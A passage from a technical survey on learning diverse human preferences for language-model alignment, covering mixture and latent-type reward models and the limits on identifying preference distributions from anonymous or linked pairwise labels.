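where π is the usual constant, 3.14. If a person has equal weights on two basis functions that give score differences of 3 and −1, μ is 1 and s² is 4. The ordinary formula would predict 73%, but VRF predicts 65%, because it is unsure which basis function suits the person.

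VRF was 2.1 points more accurate than a single model for known PRISM annotators and 1.4 points more accurate for new ones. For the real TL;DR workers, with 150 labels per known worker, the gains were 1.8 points for known workers and 2.0 for new ones. The probabilities improved more than the accuracy did. On PRISM, log loss fell from 0.686 to 0.635. Predicting 50% every time gives 0.693, so the single model's probabilities were only slightly better than that, even though it picked the right response 60% of the time. Part of VRF's improvement in log loss may come from making less extreme predictions for everyone. Comparing it with a single model whose score differences are scaled down would help test this.

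These small gains don't show that PRISM's annotators mostly agree. A few labels give little information about any one annotator, and response noise limits how accurately even a perfect model can predict a person's choices.

### Discrete types with EM-DPO

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) assumes that the population consists of K types and trains a language model for each. Its EM-DPO algorithm starts with equal type frequencies η_k and then alternates between two steps.

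- **Expectation:** compute the probability that annotator j belongs to type k, using

γ_jk = η_k × P_k(label 1) × P_k(label 2) × … / [the sum of the same product over all types]

- **Maximization:** set each η_k to the average of γ_jk over annotators, and retrain each type's model with annotator j's labels weighted by γ_jk.

Here P_k is the probability that type k's model gives to the annotator's recorded choice. Suppose two types are equally common, and one picks detailed responses 80% of the time and the other 30%. Someone who picks a detailed response once has a 73% chance of belonging to the first type. Picking detailed responses in four comparisons out of five raises that to 94%.

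The structure resembles the Dawid–Skene algorithm, but the hidden quantity is the annotator's type instead of the correct answer. A coherent minority can therefore get its own model, whereas Dawid–Skene would have given its members low reliability scores. The formula assumes that a person's type doesn't influence which prompts they judge. PRISM breaks this assumption because its participants chose their own topics.

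Chidambaram and colleagues tested the algorithm only on simulated annotators. They generated 1,500 annotators with 32 labels each from opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, and tested on 400 new ones. Averaged over the four countries, accuracy was 73.5% for EM-DPO and 73.0% for a single model. Training with each person's country known gave 74.0%, so there was little room to improve on the single model. The evaluation also favored EM-DPO, because it used whichever of its models best suited each country.

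A second test gave each simulated person one label and included two types with exactly opposite tastes. EM-DPO averaged 57.2% and the single model 57.0%, although models trained with the types known reached 74.8%. With one binary label per person, linking labels adds nothing, because no person has two labels to connect. (The paper also gives conditions under which richer choices identify the type distribution, which a later section takes up.)

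### Too few labels to locate anyone

PAL's ideal points raise the question of how many labels it takes to place someone on a map. *One for All* (2022) considers people who have different ideal points but measure distance in the same way. Everyone might agree, for example, that a factual error matters more than an extra paragraph. If d numbers describe each response, the squared distance from response x to ideal point u is

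(x − u)ᵀ M (x − u)

where M is a shared matrix that sets how much each direction counts. Learning M from one person takes on the order of d² comparisons. Spreading the work over many people reduces this to the order of d comparisons each, about as many as it takes to find a person's ideal point anyway.

Wang, So and Vinayak (2024) proved in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* that if each person gives d or fewer comparisons, and the responses have no special structure, the answers provide no information about M, even with infinitely many people. This remains true if people report exactly how much closer one response is than the other.

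A one-dimensional example shows why. Someone compares responses at 0 and 2, and reports that the squared distance to the response at 0 is smaller by 2. This fits both M = 1 with an ideal point of 0.5 and M = 2 with an ideal point of 0.75, and any other positive M also fits with a suitable ideal point. Each new person adds one equation and one new unknown, their ideal point. A second comparison from the same person, between 0 and 4, would determine M, because the difference would be 12 if M = 1 and 20 if M = 2.

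In practice, the numbers far exceed this limit. Bose and colleagues start from 4,096-dimensional embeddings, and their PRISM annotators gave about four labels each.

Wang, So and Vinayak show how to recover M when responses fall into categories that each vary along only a few directions. If a category has r dimensions, the number of comparisons needed to learn its part of M depends on r instead of d. Combining the parts from enough categories determines the whole matrix. With d = 10, M has 55 free numbers and a two-dimensional category fixes three of them, so recovering M takes at least 19 categories.

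PAL avoids the limit differently, by assuming that everyone's ideal point is a mixture of a few prototypes. Hierarchical models can instead rely on assigning comparisons at random. The impossibility proof allows any ideal points, including ones that depend on which comparison a person received. Under random assignment, people who compare 0 with 2 have the same average ideal point as people who compare 0 with 4. In the one-dimensional example, the two groups' average answers then determine M, even with one comparison per person. Random assignment can therefore replace some of the labels each person would otherwise have to provide.

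### Is the cloud of embeddings the type distribution?

A developer who has fitted one of these models can plot every annotator's vector. It is tempting to read the resulting cloud as a picture of how preferences vary in the population, or at least among the annotators. (Correcting for an unrepresentative pool is a separate step, covered in the last section.)

The first difficulty is that the cloud has no natural scale or shape. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that multiplying all the features by any invertible matrix, then undoing the change in the annotators' vectors, leaves every prediction the same. Two different-looking clouds can therefore describe the same people. A developer can avoid this by fixing a set of comparisons and plotting each annotator's predicted log odds on them. Even then, the plot shows only differences along features the network has learned.

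Shrinkage is harder to deal with. Suppose the true log odds have variance τ² across people, and the estimate from one person's labels has error variance V. The raw estimates have variance τ² + V, which is too wide. Estimates that move towards the mean by the best amount have variance

τ² × τ² / (τ² + V)

which is too narrow. For the raters in PRISM with the fewest ratings, Raj found that V was about four times τ². The table shows what this ratio would do to a normal distribution of types.

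| | Standard deviation | More than one true standard deviation above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| True types | 1.00 | 16% |
| Shrunken estimates | 0.45 | 1% |
| Raw estimates | 2.24 | 33% |

A group that makes up a sixth of the population almost disappears from the distribution of shrunken estimates, even though each person's estimate is as accurate as possible. VPL's KL term and Shenfeld and colleagues' penalty both shrink vectors this way. LoRe can make the opposite error because it fits new annotators' weights without a penalty. After one label, the best fit puts all of a person's weight on whichever basis function most favours the chosen response.

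To detect shrinkage, a developer can take annotators with many labels, randomly discard most of those labels, and refit the annotators' vectors. If the vectors move closer together, their spread depends on the number of labels. A developer can also simulate annotators with a known spread, give them as many labels as the real ones have, and measure how much of that spread the method recovers.

With methods that produce a distribution for each person, like VPL and VRF, one remedy is to plot a random draw from each distribution instead of its centre. If the model is right, the draws have the correct variance τ². But when V is four times τ², four fifths of that variance comes from the uncertainty within each person's distribution, so the width of the plot depends heavily on the population width assumed or estimated in the model.

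Discrete types have a similar problem. Suppose 80% of people belong to a type that picks detailed responses 80% of the time, and 20% belong to a type that picks them 30% of the time. After one label, even someone who picked the concise response has a 53% chance of belonging to the majority type, so assigning each person to their most likely type would put everyone in the majority. Averaging the probabilities γ_jk gives the correct minority share of 20%, but only because the calculation started with the correct type frequencies and choice rates.

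Models can also find types that don't exist. In the linked layout from the first section, 300 annotators give 40 labels each. If they all have the same 60% chance of choosing the longer response, splitting them at the median of how often they chose it gives one group that chose it about 66% of the time and another that chose it about 54% of the time. With ten labels each, the split would be about 72% and 48%, which looks like two groups with opposite preferences. Adding types can never worsen the best possible fit to the training labels, so a good fit to those labels is no evidence that the types are real.

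Held-out labels from the same annotators can expose false types. In this example, both groups would choose the longer response about 60% of the time in new comparisons. A developer can choose K by the log loss on such labels. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest looking for the point where the importance of further dimensions levels off, which was at about six dimensions in their version of PRISM. But language models supplied many of the judgments in that data, so the figure may not apply to people.

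A developer can also measure how much annotators differ without fitting types or shrinking estimates. The developer splits each annotator's labels at random into two halves and computes how often the annotator chose the longer response in each half. Chance errors in the two halves are independent, so the covariance between the two rates across annotators estimates the variance of their true rates. The covariance would be about zero if every annotator had a 60% chance of choosing the longer response, and about 0.04 if half had an 80% chance and half had a 40% chance. Like the crossed model, this method requires comparisons to be randomly assigned to annotators.

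## What anonymous single choices can and cannot reveal

Splitting each annotator's labels into halves only works if the developer knows which labels came from the same person. With one anonymous choice from each of a million people, a developer can still learn a good deal, but usually can't determine the type distribution, however many more people answer.

Suppose people differ only in how they feel about length. Half the population puts a weight of β on it and the other half a weight of −β. If A is longer than B by x, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the share who choose A as

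½σ(βx) + ½σ(−βx) = ½

because σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t). The share is 50% for every comparison and every β. If β = 0, nobody cares about length and everyone picks at random. If β = 5 and x = 1, half the population picks the longer response 99% of the time and the other half picks the shorter one 99% of the time. The labels have the same distribution in both cases, so a hierarchical model fitted to them would return its prior for β unchanged.

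If half of a population prefers longer responses and the other half equally strongly prefers shorter ones, each response in a comparison is chosen 50% of the time. The same is true if they disagree about warmth instead, so the labels can't be used to identify what people disagree about. Ge and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that single choices aren't enough to determine how much people's utilities vary. Half their population has type θ and the other half has its exact opposite, −θ. A response that scores highly along θ pleases one half as much as it displeases the other, while a response at right angles to θ leaves everyone indifferent. Both responses have an average utility of zero, and they can't be distinguished from the labels.

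### How much a single share leaves open

The same problem arises at every share except 0% and 100%, not just at an even split. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean*, work out how much a single share leaves undetermined. They also allow for a person having no preference, finding the responses impossible to compare, or wanting to abstain, all of which a forced choice hides.

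For one comparison, let m be a person's chance of preferring A minus their chance of preferring B, and let a be their chance of a "non-binary" response, meaning neither. Three quantities then describe the population:

- the aggregate preference μ, which is the average of m
- lasting disagreement τ, which is the variance of m between people
- the non-binary mass α, which is the average of a

The model assumes that people who must choose but have no preference toss a fair coin. The share who choose A is then (1 + μ)/2, so anonymous labels determine μ. They are compatible with any values of τ and α that satisfy

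α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

The first limit holds because non-binary responses add nothing to μ. If they make up 60% of responses, μ can't exceed 0.4. The second holds because m² ≤ |m| ≤ 1 − a for each person, and averaging over people gives μ² + τ ≤ 1 − α. Saravanan and colleagues also prove that every point within these limits corresponds to some possible population.

A 70% share means μ = 0.4. If α = 0, τ can be anything from 0 to 0.84. The table shows the four corners of the region.

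| Population in which 70% choose A | α | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A on 70% of occasions and B on the rest | 0 | 0 |
| 70% always prefer A and 30% always prefer B | 0 | 0.84 |
| Everyone prefers A on 40% of occasions and has no preference on the rest | 0.6 | 0 |
| 40% always prefer A and 60% never have a preference | 0.6 | 0.24 |

(Because m runs from −1 to 1, τ is four times the between-person variance in the first section, which can be at most 0.21 for a 70% share.)

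A developer would want to average away the noise in the first of these populations, personalize in the second, and ask people more questions in the last two. Saravanan and colleagues simulated three kinds of comparison with the same set of shares, so that only τ and α differed. With 512 anonymous labels per comparison, a rule based on those labels alone performed near chance at telling the three kinds apart.

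The assumption that people with no preference flip a fair coin is generous. Suppose 60% of people have no preference but pick the longer response when forced to choose, 10% prefer the longer response, and 30% prefer the shorter one. The longer response gets 70% of the labels, although people with a preference favour the shorter one by three to one. Even the sign of μ estimated from these labels would be wrong.

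### Combining many comparisons

So far we have considered each comparison separately. But each person has the same preference type across all comparisons, so the shares choosing each response on many comparisons might together narrow down the distribution of types. *Learning Populations of Preferences via Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Tatli, Chen and Vinayak, 2024) studies when this works. It assumes that people have ideal points, as in PAL, that they always choose the response closer to their ideal point, and that each person answers one comparison.

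If responses differ only in length, anonymous single choices can reveal how ideal lengths are distributed across the population. People with an ideal below 150 words choose a 100-word response over a 200-word one, and people with an ideal below 300 words choose 200 words over 400. Suppose 30% choose 100 words over 200, and 75% choose 200 over 400. Then 30% of the population has an ideal below 150 words, 45% has one between 150 and 300, and 25% has one above 300. Each further comparison adds another cutoff and the share of people below it, so the shares determine the proportion in every interval.

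With two features, ideal points lie on a plane, and each comparison draws a line across it midway between the two responses. Three lines can divide the plane into seven regions, each with its own pattern of answers. The three shares, together with the fact that the proportions add up to 1, give only four equations for seven unknowns. Tatli and colleagues give two populations that no single-answer survey on these three comparisons could tell apart:

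| Answers to the three comparisons | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, B | 50% | 0% |
| B, A, A | 50% | 0% |
| A, A, A | 0% | 50% |
| B, A, B | 0% | 50% |
| **Shares choosing A** | **50%, 100%, 50%** | **50%, 100%, 50%** |

In population 1, people who choose A in the first comparison always choose B in the third, whereas in population 2 they always choose A again.

Knowing which types exist doesn't necessarily let us recover their proportions. In another of their examples, both populations contain the same four types, in proportions of 30%, 40%, 10% and 20% in one and 20%, 30%, 20% and 30% in the other, yet the same share of people chooses each option in every comparison. The shares do determine the proportions in some cases where people mostly agree. If everyone chooses A in the first comparison and B in the third, people differ only on the second, and the share choosing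 each option there gives the size of each group.

Adding comparisons makes the shortfall of equations worse, because the number of regions grows faster than the number of equations. With two features, 100 comparisons can create 5,051 regions but supply only 101 equations. Tatli and colleagues suggest choosing among the compatible distributions by assuming that neighbouring regions contain similar numbers of people, so the smoothness of the resulting estimate comes from that assumption rather than from the data.

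### Limits on the size of a group

Even when the shares don't determine a group's size, they limit it. Suppose 90% of people prefer the answer with sources in one comparison, and 80% prefer the warmer answer in another. The group that makes both choices can't exceed 80%. At most 20% of people prefer the colder answer, so at least 70% must make both choices. Tatli and colleagues generalise this reasoning. A group can be no larger than the smallest share that includes it, and no smaller than any such share minus the maximum sizes of the other groups in it. With finite data, the limits also need a margin for sampling error.

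If both shares are 50%, the same calculation allows anything from 0% to 50%. The range is therefore narrowest when people nearly agree and widest on contested comparisons, where a developer most wants to know how people divide.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives a simple upper limit on the size of groups defined by their favourite response. Everyone whose favourite is A chooses A over any alternative, so this group can be no larger than A's lowest share against another response. Sometimes these limits determine the group sizes exactly. In the first section's cycle of three equal groups, each response's lowest share is one third. The three limits add up to exactly 1, so each group must make up a third of the population. But if every pair splits 50–50, each limit is 50%, and any one of the three responses could be nobody's favourite.

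Real data can fall well short of the first case. When Kim and colleagues calculated the limits from 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the limits averaged 19%, whereas the true proportions must average 5%. Kim and colleagues want a model to produce each response about as often as people favour it, so they set its probabilities in proportion to these limits. They also prove that, with M responses, no method based on pairwise shares can always guarantee every group more than 2/M of its proportional due, which is a tenth for 20 responses.

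Both kinds of limit assume that people answer consistently. If A is everyone's favourite but people choose it only 70% of the time, the calculation gives an upper limit of 70% for the share of people who favour A, when the true share is 100%.

### If every possible comparison were available

Tatli and colleagues' negative result applies to a fixed list of comparisons. Even if one asked about every possible combination of features, with a different anonymous person answering each time, what the answers reveal would still depend heavily on what one assumes about people.

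Each preference type is a point on a sphere, or on a circle if there are only two features, and its direction shows what the person cares about. A comparison is also a direction, running from B's features to A's. Someone who always picks the response with higher utility chooses A if their type lies in the half of the sphere centred on that direction. The preference share is therefore the proportion of the population in that hemisphere. The *hemispherical transform* turns a type distribution into the shares for all directions, and recovering the distribution means reversing it.

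The choice shares don't fully determine the distribution of preferences. Every hemisphere contains exactly one of any two opposite types (leaving aside types on the boundary), so adding the same number of people to both types adds equally to both sides of every comparison. The shares therefore show how much more common a type is than its opposite, but not how common the two are together. The following populations illustrate this with types who care only about length or only about warmth.

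| What the person wants | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Longer responses | 40% | 25% |
| Shorter responses | 20% | 5% |
| Warmer responses | 30% | 45% |
| Colder responses | 10% | 25% |

In both populations, 70% of people choose a response that is longer and warmer than the alternative, and 50% choose one that is longer but colder. The two populations also split identically on every other comparison, even though 60% of population 1 cares about length, compared with 30% of population 2.

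The average type is also the same. In both populations, the average weight on length is 0.20 (0.40 − 0.20 in the first and 0.25 − 0.05 in the second), and so is the average weight on warmth. Opposite types cancel in the average, so it depends only on the differences that the shares reveal. This is why Ge and colleagues can recover the average from one choice per person. Their method is to ask each person about a random direction, average the directions in which people chose A (counting the rest as zero), and divide by a known constant, which is 1/π for two features. The directions in which any one person would choose A fill the hemisphere around their type. When these directions are averaged, their sideways parts cancel, which leaves an arrow pointing at the type.

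The number of people this requires grows in proportion to the number of features. It also works if people choose inconsistently, provided that their choice probabilities all follow the same formula, such as Bradley–Terry. The formula affects only the constant, which changes the length of the average but not its direction, so a developer can rank responses by average utility without knowing the formula.

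A developer who wants to avoid divisive responses needs to know more than the average utility. One way to avoid them is to score each response by its average utility minus the standard deviation of people's utilities. Suppose one response is one unit longer than normal and another is one unit warmer. Each has an average utility of 0.20 in both populations. In population 1, the longer response scores −0.55 and the warmer one −0.40, so the developer should choose the warmer one. In population 2, the scores are −0.31 and −0.61, so the longer one is better. The developer can't determine from the labels which population answered.

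### Ruling out opposites

Gautier and Kitamura (2011), in *Nonparametric Estimation in Random Coefficients Binary Choice Models*, recover the whole distribution by assuming that all types lie within a single hemisphere, so that nobody has an exact opposite. The difference between a type's frequency and its opposite's is then the type's own frequency. The restriction is often reasonable in economics, where one can assume that everyone would rather pay less.

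For preference data, the equivalent might be that everyone prefers the more accurate response, other things being equal. One such shared preference is enough, even if people differ over everything else. Suppose a person's utility is accuracy plus w times length, where w is β for half the population and −β for the other half. People then compare two responses, one of which is one unit longer but less accurate by d. If they always choose the response with higher utility, 50% pick the longer one while d is below β, and nobody does once d is above it. The value of d at which the share drops is therefore β, which cannot be recovered from comparisons that vary only length.

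Ideal-point models automatically satisfy the restriction because they assume that everyone likes a response less the farther it is from their ideal. The ambiguity Tatli and colleagues describe would therefore disappear if a developer could ask about pairs of responses everywhere on the map.

Gautier and Kitamura point out that the restriction is testable. If it holds, there must be some direction in which everyone makes the same choice. For example, annotators should all choose the same response when two responses differ only in accuracy. In practice, a few careless clicks would break that unanimity.

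The result needs two further conditions that preference datasets rarely meet. Comparisons must cover every direction, which rules out features that take only a few values or have a limited range. For example, a developer would need pairs in which one response is slightly warmer and vastly less accurate than the other, as well as the reverse, and language models seldom produce such pairs unprompted. People's types must also be unrelated to the comparisons they receive, which is doubtful when users judge responses to their own prompts.

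Reversing the transform also magnifies small errors. If types formed 21 evenly spaced clusters around a circle, with a density proportional to 1 + cos(21 × angle), every share would lie between 48.5% and 51.5%, compared with 50% if types were spread evenly. Distinguishing 51.5% from 50% at two standard errors takes over 4,000 labels in a single direction. Gautier and Kitamura's estimator therefore smooths the distribution, which also blurs fine detail such as these clusters.

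The restriction also does not separate lasting disagreement between people from noise in their responses. One of the model's random weights includes the randomness in each choice, so the recovered distribution describes preferences at the moment of choosing. To interpret it as a distribution of stable preferences, a developer has to assume how much each person's preferences vary from moment to moment.

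### Whether the average reward is learnable

Shirali and colleagues prove that, with at least two responses and two types of user, no algorithm can learn from anonymous data how responses rank by average reward. This is compatible with Ge and colleagues' result, although it appears to conflict with it, because the two results rest on different assumptions about how strong people's preferences can be.

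Shirali and colleagues call the ranking learnable if some algorithm beats chance by a fixed margin for every possible population. The number of labels it needs may depend on that margin and on the average rewards, but on nothing else about the population. One of their proofs uses this restriction. Suppose everyone values A above B by 1, so that 73% choose A. Now make 90% of people indifferent and let the other 10% value A above B by 10. The average difference is still 1, but the share choosing A falls to 55%. If 1% of people value A above B by 100 and the rest are indifferent, it falls to 50.5%. Because there is no limit on how strongly someone can feel, the share can be arbitrarily close to 50%, so no number of labels fixed in advance is enough for every population.

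That argument alone does not settle whether unlimited labels could reveal the average. Another of their proofs uses populations made up of two equal groups, which choose A with probabilities of 2/3 + s and 2/3 − s, so the overall share choosing A is always 2/3. Under Bradley–Terry, the average reward difference is 0.69 when s = 0 but 1.41 when s = 0.3.

The same freedom can reverse a ranking. Suppose 90% of people choose A 55% of the time, and the other 10% choose B 95% of the time. The overall share is exactly 50%, but the average reward favours B by 0.11. Swapping A and B gives another population with a 50% share, but with an average that favours A. Anonymous labels on this comparison cannot distinguish the two populations, however many are collected.

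Shirali and colleagues also consider estimators that minimise an average loss over individual labels, as most training does. They prove that no such estimator can consistently estimate how much reward differences vary between people, because the expected loss depends only on the share of people choosing each option. In the example with two equal groups, the share is 2/3 whether s = 0 or s = 0.3, but the variance of the reward difference rises from zero to about 3.8.

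Ge and colleagues exclude such cases by giving every type vector a norm of 1, so everyone has the same total strength of preference to divide among the features. Someone who cares more about length must care less about something else, which affects their choices in other comparisons. The method can detect those effects because Ge and colleagues also assume that utility is linear and that comparisons cover every direction. Shirali and colleagues allow one person to care more than another about everything, and they don't tie rewards to features, so other comparisons needn't reveal anything about this one.

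Labels can't show which assumption is right if people always choose the response they prefer. Suppose 60% of people want longer responses with a weight of 1, and 40% want shorter ones with a weight of 3. Ge and colleagues' method would find an average weight of 0.20 in favour of longer responses, although the average reward favours shorter ones by 0.60. Their average in effect gives everyone an equal say. A developer may well want that, but it is a decision about how much each person should count, and the data can't confirm that people's preferences are equally strong.

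Under Bradley–Terry, people who care more choose more consistently, so choices that vary from one occasion to the next carry some information about strength of preference. If utility is also linear in the features, a developer can use this by comparing responses that barely differ. A's share then differs from 50% by about a quarter of the average reward difference. In the example with 90% and 10% groups, making the responses a tenth as far apart lowers A's share from 50% to 49.7%, which correctly indicates that the average favours B. Detecting that gap at two standard errors takes more than 100,000 labels, and the inference depends on the exact shape of the Bradley–Terry curve near 50%. The inference also treats consistency as strength of preference, so a careful annotator with mild preferences would count for more than a careless one with strong preferences.

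## Extra data that makes the distribution identifiable

A developer can resolve most of these ambiguities by collecting slightly more data than one anonymous choice per comparison. Which extra data to collect depends on what the developer wants to estimate, because each kind resolves a different ambiguity and requires different assumptions.

| Extra data | What it determines | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
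| A second annotator on the same comparison | How much shares vary across comparisons | Annotators are independent draws from the population |
| The same annotator on the same comparison again | How much of the disagreement is lasting | People answer afresh the second time |
| The same annotator on a different comparison | The type distribution | Utility is linear in known features |
| A choice among three responses | The type distribution | Choices follow the logistic formula |
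| A report of strong preference | The type distribution | "Strong" means the same to everyone |
| An option to abstain | How often people have no preference | People abstain only when they have none |
| Ratings against two quality cutoffs | The average and spread of each response's score | Scores follow a normal distribution |

### A second annotator on each comparison

Suppose half of all single labels go to A. Annotators could be evenly split on every comparison, or they could all prefer A on half the comparisons and all prefer B on the rest. A second annotation per comparison distinguishes these cases, because two annotators would agree half the time in the first case and always in the second.

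If a share p of the population prefers A in a comparison, two independent annotators both choose A with probability p². The fraction of comparisons on which both choose A therefore estimates the average of p², and subtracting the square of the average p gives the variance of p. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) gives the example of flipping each of many coins twice and finding that the four possible outcomes are equally common. The average of p is then 1/2 and the average of p² is 1/4, so the variance is zero. Nearly every coin must therefore be fair, even though two flips reveal very little about any particular coin.

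With t annotators per comparison, a developer can estimate the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵗ, which are the first t *moments* of the spread. If X of the t annotators choose A, the quantity

X(X − 1) / [t(t − 1)]

averages to p², and similar products give the higher powers. Seven votes out of ten give 42/90, or 0.47. Squaring the vote fraction would give 0.49, which is too high on average because it counts chance variation among the ten annotators as variation between comparisons.

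Two moments may not be enough to choose between the first section's two explanations of InstructGPT's agreement rate, which were an 84–16 split on every comparison, or unanimity on 45% of comparisons and an even split on the rest. If the responses are labeled A and B at random, the shares preferring A are symmetric around 50%, and both cases have the same mean and variance. A third annotator wouldn't help, since symmetry fixes the third moment, and all three would agree on 59% of comparisons in either case. Four annotators would all agree on 49% of comparisons in the first case and 52% in the second.

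More labels per comparison narrow the possibilities further. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) studies choosing the distribution of shares that makes the observed vote counts most probable, without assuming a beta or normal shape as the hierarchical models above do. It measures error by the average distance the shares would have to move to turn the estimated distribution into the true one. When there are many more comparisons than labels per comparison, this error shrinks like 1/t, where t is the number of labels per comparison, and no method can do better by more than a constant factor. The error of the distribution of raw vote fractions generally shrinks like 1/√t, so halving it takes four times as many labels per comparison instead of twice as many.

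### Separating disagreement from a model's ignorance

Pairs of labels can also reveal variation in preference shares that a model misses. In the story example from the section on pooling, single labels couldn't show whether all the shares were 0.68 or half were 0.90 and half 0.46. With two annotators per prompt, both would choose A on 46% of prompts in the first case and 51% in the second. The exact difference is 0.0484, which is the grouping loss in that example.

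A developer can train a model to estimate its own uncertainty about the share of people who prefer A by having it jointly predict two people's labels for the same comparison. If the model has learned that the share is exactly 68%, the first person's label shouldn't change its prediction for the second. But if it can't distinguish a competition entry from a bedtime story, a first vote for A is evidence that the story is a competition entry, and the predicted probability that the second person chooses A should rise from 68% to 75%. The stronger the predicted link between the two labels, the more uncertain the model is about the share. The remaining variation in the labels comes from disagreement among people.

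*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) shows that if a model of this kind is second-order calibrated, its estimate of the disagreement is correct on average over comparisons with the same prediction, whatever the distribution of the data. Second-order calibration means, roughly, that pairs of labels on those comparisons follow the predicted frequencies. In the story example, it would separate the disagreement from the grouping loss, which single labels couldn't do. A developer can also calibrate an existing model this way after training. The guarantee requires at least two independent labels on each comparison used for calibration, and it doesn't cover individual comparisons.

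This largely avoids Barber's limit on confidence intervals, which requires a 90% interval to average at least 0.84 in length when no comparison repeats and every share is 0.68. Suppose we have enough pairs to establish that the variance of the shares is at most 0.0025, a standard deviation of 0.05. Then, by Chebyshev's inequality, at least 90% of the shares lie within 0.16 of the average, which gives an interval of length 0.32 without assuming that similar comparisons have similar shares.

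The two annotators must be independent draws from the same population, though. Suppose that in every comparison, 70% of younger people and 40% of older people prefer the first option. If a developer gives half the comparisons to two younger annotators and half to two older ones, the standard deviation of the shares estimated from the pairs will be 0.15, even though the share in the whole population is the same for every comparison.

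### Asking the same person twice

Separating lasting disagreement from response noise takes a same-annotator repeat. Let q be a person's probability of choosing A in a given comparison, so that the share p is the average of q. Two different people disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), while one person gives two different answers with probability 2q(1 − q). The first section split p(1 − p) into the variance of q between people and the average of q(1 − q). Doubling both sides and rearranging gives

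disagreement between people − self-contradiction = 2 × variance of q = τ/2

where τ is the measure of lasting disagreement that Saravanan and colleagues use, which is four times the variance of q.

Suppose 70% of people choose A, and 12% of people who see the comparison again change their answer. Two different people disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. τ is twice the difference between these two rates, or 2 × (0.42 − 0.12) = 0.60. The maximum τ for a 70% share is 0.84, so about 71% of the variation in labels comes from lasting disagreement.

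The result also limits how often people can lack a preference. With the 70% share alone, the limit is 60% of the time, and with τ at 0.60 it falls to 24%. But the repeats don't determine the exact figure, as these two populations show.

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 58% always want A, 18% always want B, 24% have no preference and toss a coin | 73% lean towards A and 27% towards B, but each person slips 6% of the time |
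| Share choosing A | 70% | 70% |
| Self-contradiction | 12% | 12% |

Asking a third time would barely help distinguish the two populations, because about 61% of people in the first would choose A all three times, compared with 60% in the second. Letting people abstain would distinguish the populations immediately.

The calculation assumes that the two answers are independent given the person's type. But someone who remembers choosing A may choose it again to seem consistent, or to avoid rereading two long responses. Suppose the true rate of self-contradiction is 30%, but 60% of people remember their first answer and repeat it. The observed rate would be 12%, and the developer would estimate τ at 0.60 when it is really 0.24. If everyone did this, even a population in which everybody wavers would appear to have the maximum lasting disagreement.

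Waiting longer between the two questions weakens memory, but it also gives people time to change their minds, which the calculation counts as noise. A developer could test several gaps and see whether the rate of self-contradiction levels off. Swapping the positions of the responses would also help. Someone who always clicks the response on the left looks perfectly consistent if the order stays the same and perfectly inconsistent if it changes.

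### Two different comparisons from one person

Asking each person about a second, different comparison avoids the memory problem and can reveal the type distribution. The previous section described two populations that split the same way on every comparison, although 60% of the first population cares about length and only 30% of the second does. Suppose each person answers two comparisons, and A is longer and warmer than B in the first comparison but longer and colder in the second.

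| Answers | Who gives them | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | People who want longer responses | 40% | 25% |
| A, B | People who want warmer responses | 30% | 45% |
| B, A | People who want colder responses | 10% | 25% |
| B, B | People who want shorter responses | 20% | 5% |

The difference appears only when the developer links each person's answers.

Ge and colleagues prove that two answers per person are enough to identify any type distribution under their assumptions. Their proof builds on the method for finding the average type from single answers.

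1. Single answers to comparisons in random directions determine the population average of any odd polynomial of people's types. An odd polynomial, such as a person's weight on length or the cube of that weight, changes sign between opposite types.
2. They don't determine the averages of even polynomials, such as the squared weight on length, because these have the same value for opposite types.
3. Every even power is a product of two odd ones. The square is the weight times itself, and the fourth power is the weight times its cube. The developer asks each person about two independently chosen directions, uses one answer to estimate each factor, and multiplies the results.
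4. Averaging these products over people gives the even moments. Together, the odd and even moments determine the whole distribution.

In the example, the average squared weight on length is 0.60 in population 1 and 0.30 in population 2. A developer who wants to avoid divisive responses can therefore calculate the standard deviation of people's utilities, which single answers do not determine.

Two answers from each person are always enough to learn the k-th moment, although one might expect to need k. But an identifiable distribution can still be hard to estimate, and the upper bound on the number of people needed is much larger with two answers each. For the third moment with ten features, the bound contains a factor of 10² = 100 if each person gives three answers, along with a constant of about 250. If each person gives two, the corresponding factor is 11¹¹, or about 285 billion. These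 bounds are guarantees for particular estimators, so the true gap may be much smaller.

Some uses need many moments. Ge and colleagues study how to choose a small set of responses from which each person can have their favourite. Their guarantee for coming within ε of the best set uses 2Bd/ε moments, where d is the number of features and B is the largest possible utility. With ten features, a maximum utility of 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 200 moments.

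Chidambaram and colleagues prove that one binary choice per user can't identify preferences, even with infinitely many users. They state the result more broadly, for "finite observations per user", which seems to contradict the two-answer result. But their proof relies on the previous section's population, split evenly between weights of β and −β, and a second answer from each user distinguishes that population from one in which nobody cares about length. If β = 5 and the responses differ by one unit of length, 99% of people in the split population choose the longer response both times or the shorter one both times, compared with 50% if nobody cares about length.

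Two answers linked to the same person are also enough in their Bradley–Terry model, provided that the comparisons vary sufficiently and the distribution has well-behaved moments. The probability of choosing A is 1/2 plus a function with only odd powers of the person's utility difference, so multiplying two such functions supplies the missing even powers. The disagreement therefore doesn't come from their use of Bradley–Terry choices, and the negative result is best read as applying to one binary answer per person.

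### Using linked answers to correct a model

Shirali and colleagues use linked pairs for a more modest purpose, which is to bring direct preference optimization closer to the average reward. Ordinary training treats the share as σ(d), where d is the average reward difference between A and B. The real share is the average of σ over people, which is different when people disagree. They use a closer approximation,

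share ≈ σ(d) + ½ σ″(d) V

where σ″ is the second derivative of σ, and V is the variance of the reward difference between people.

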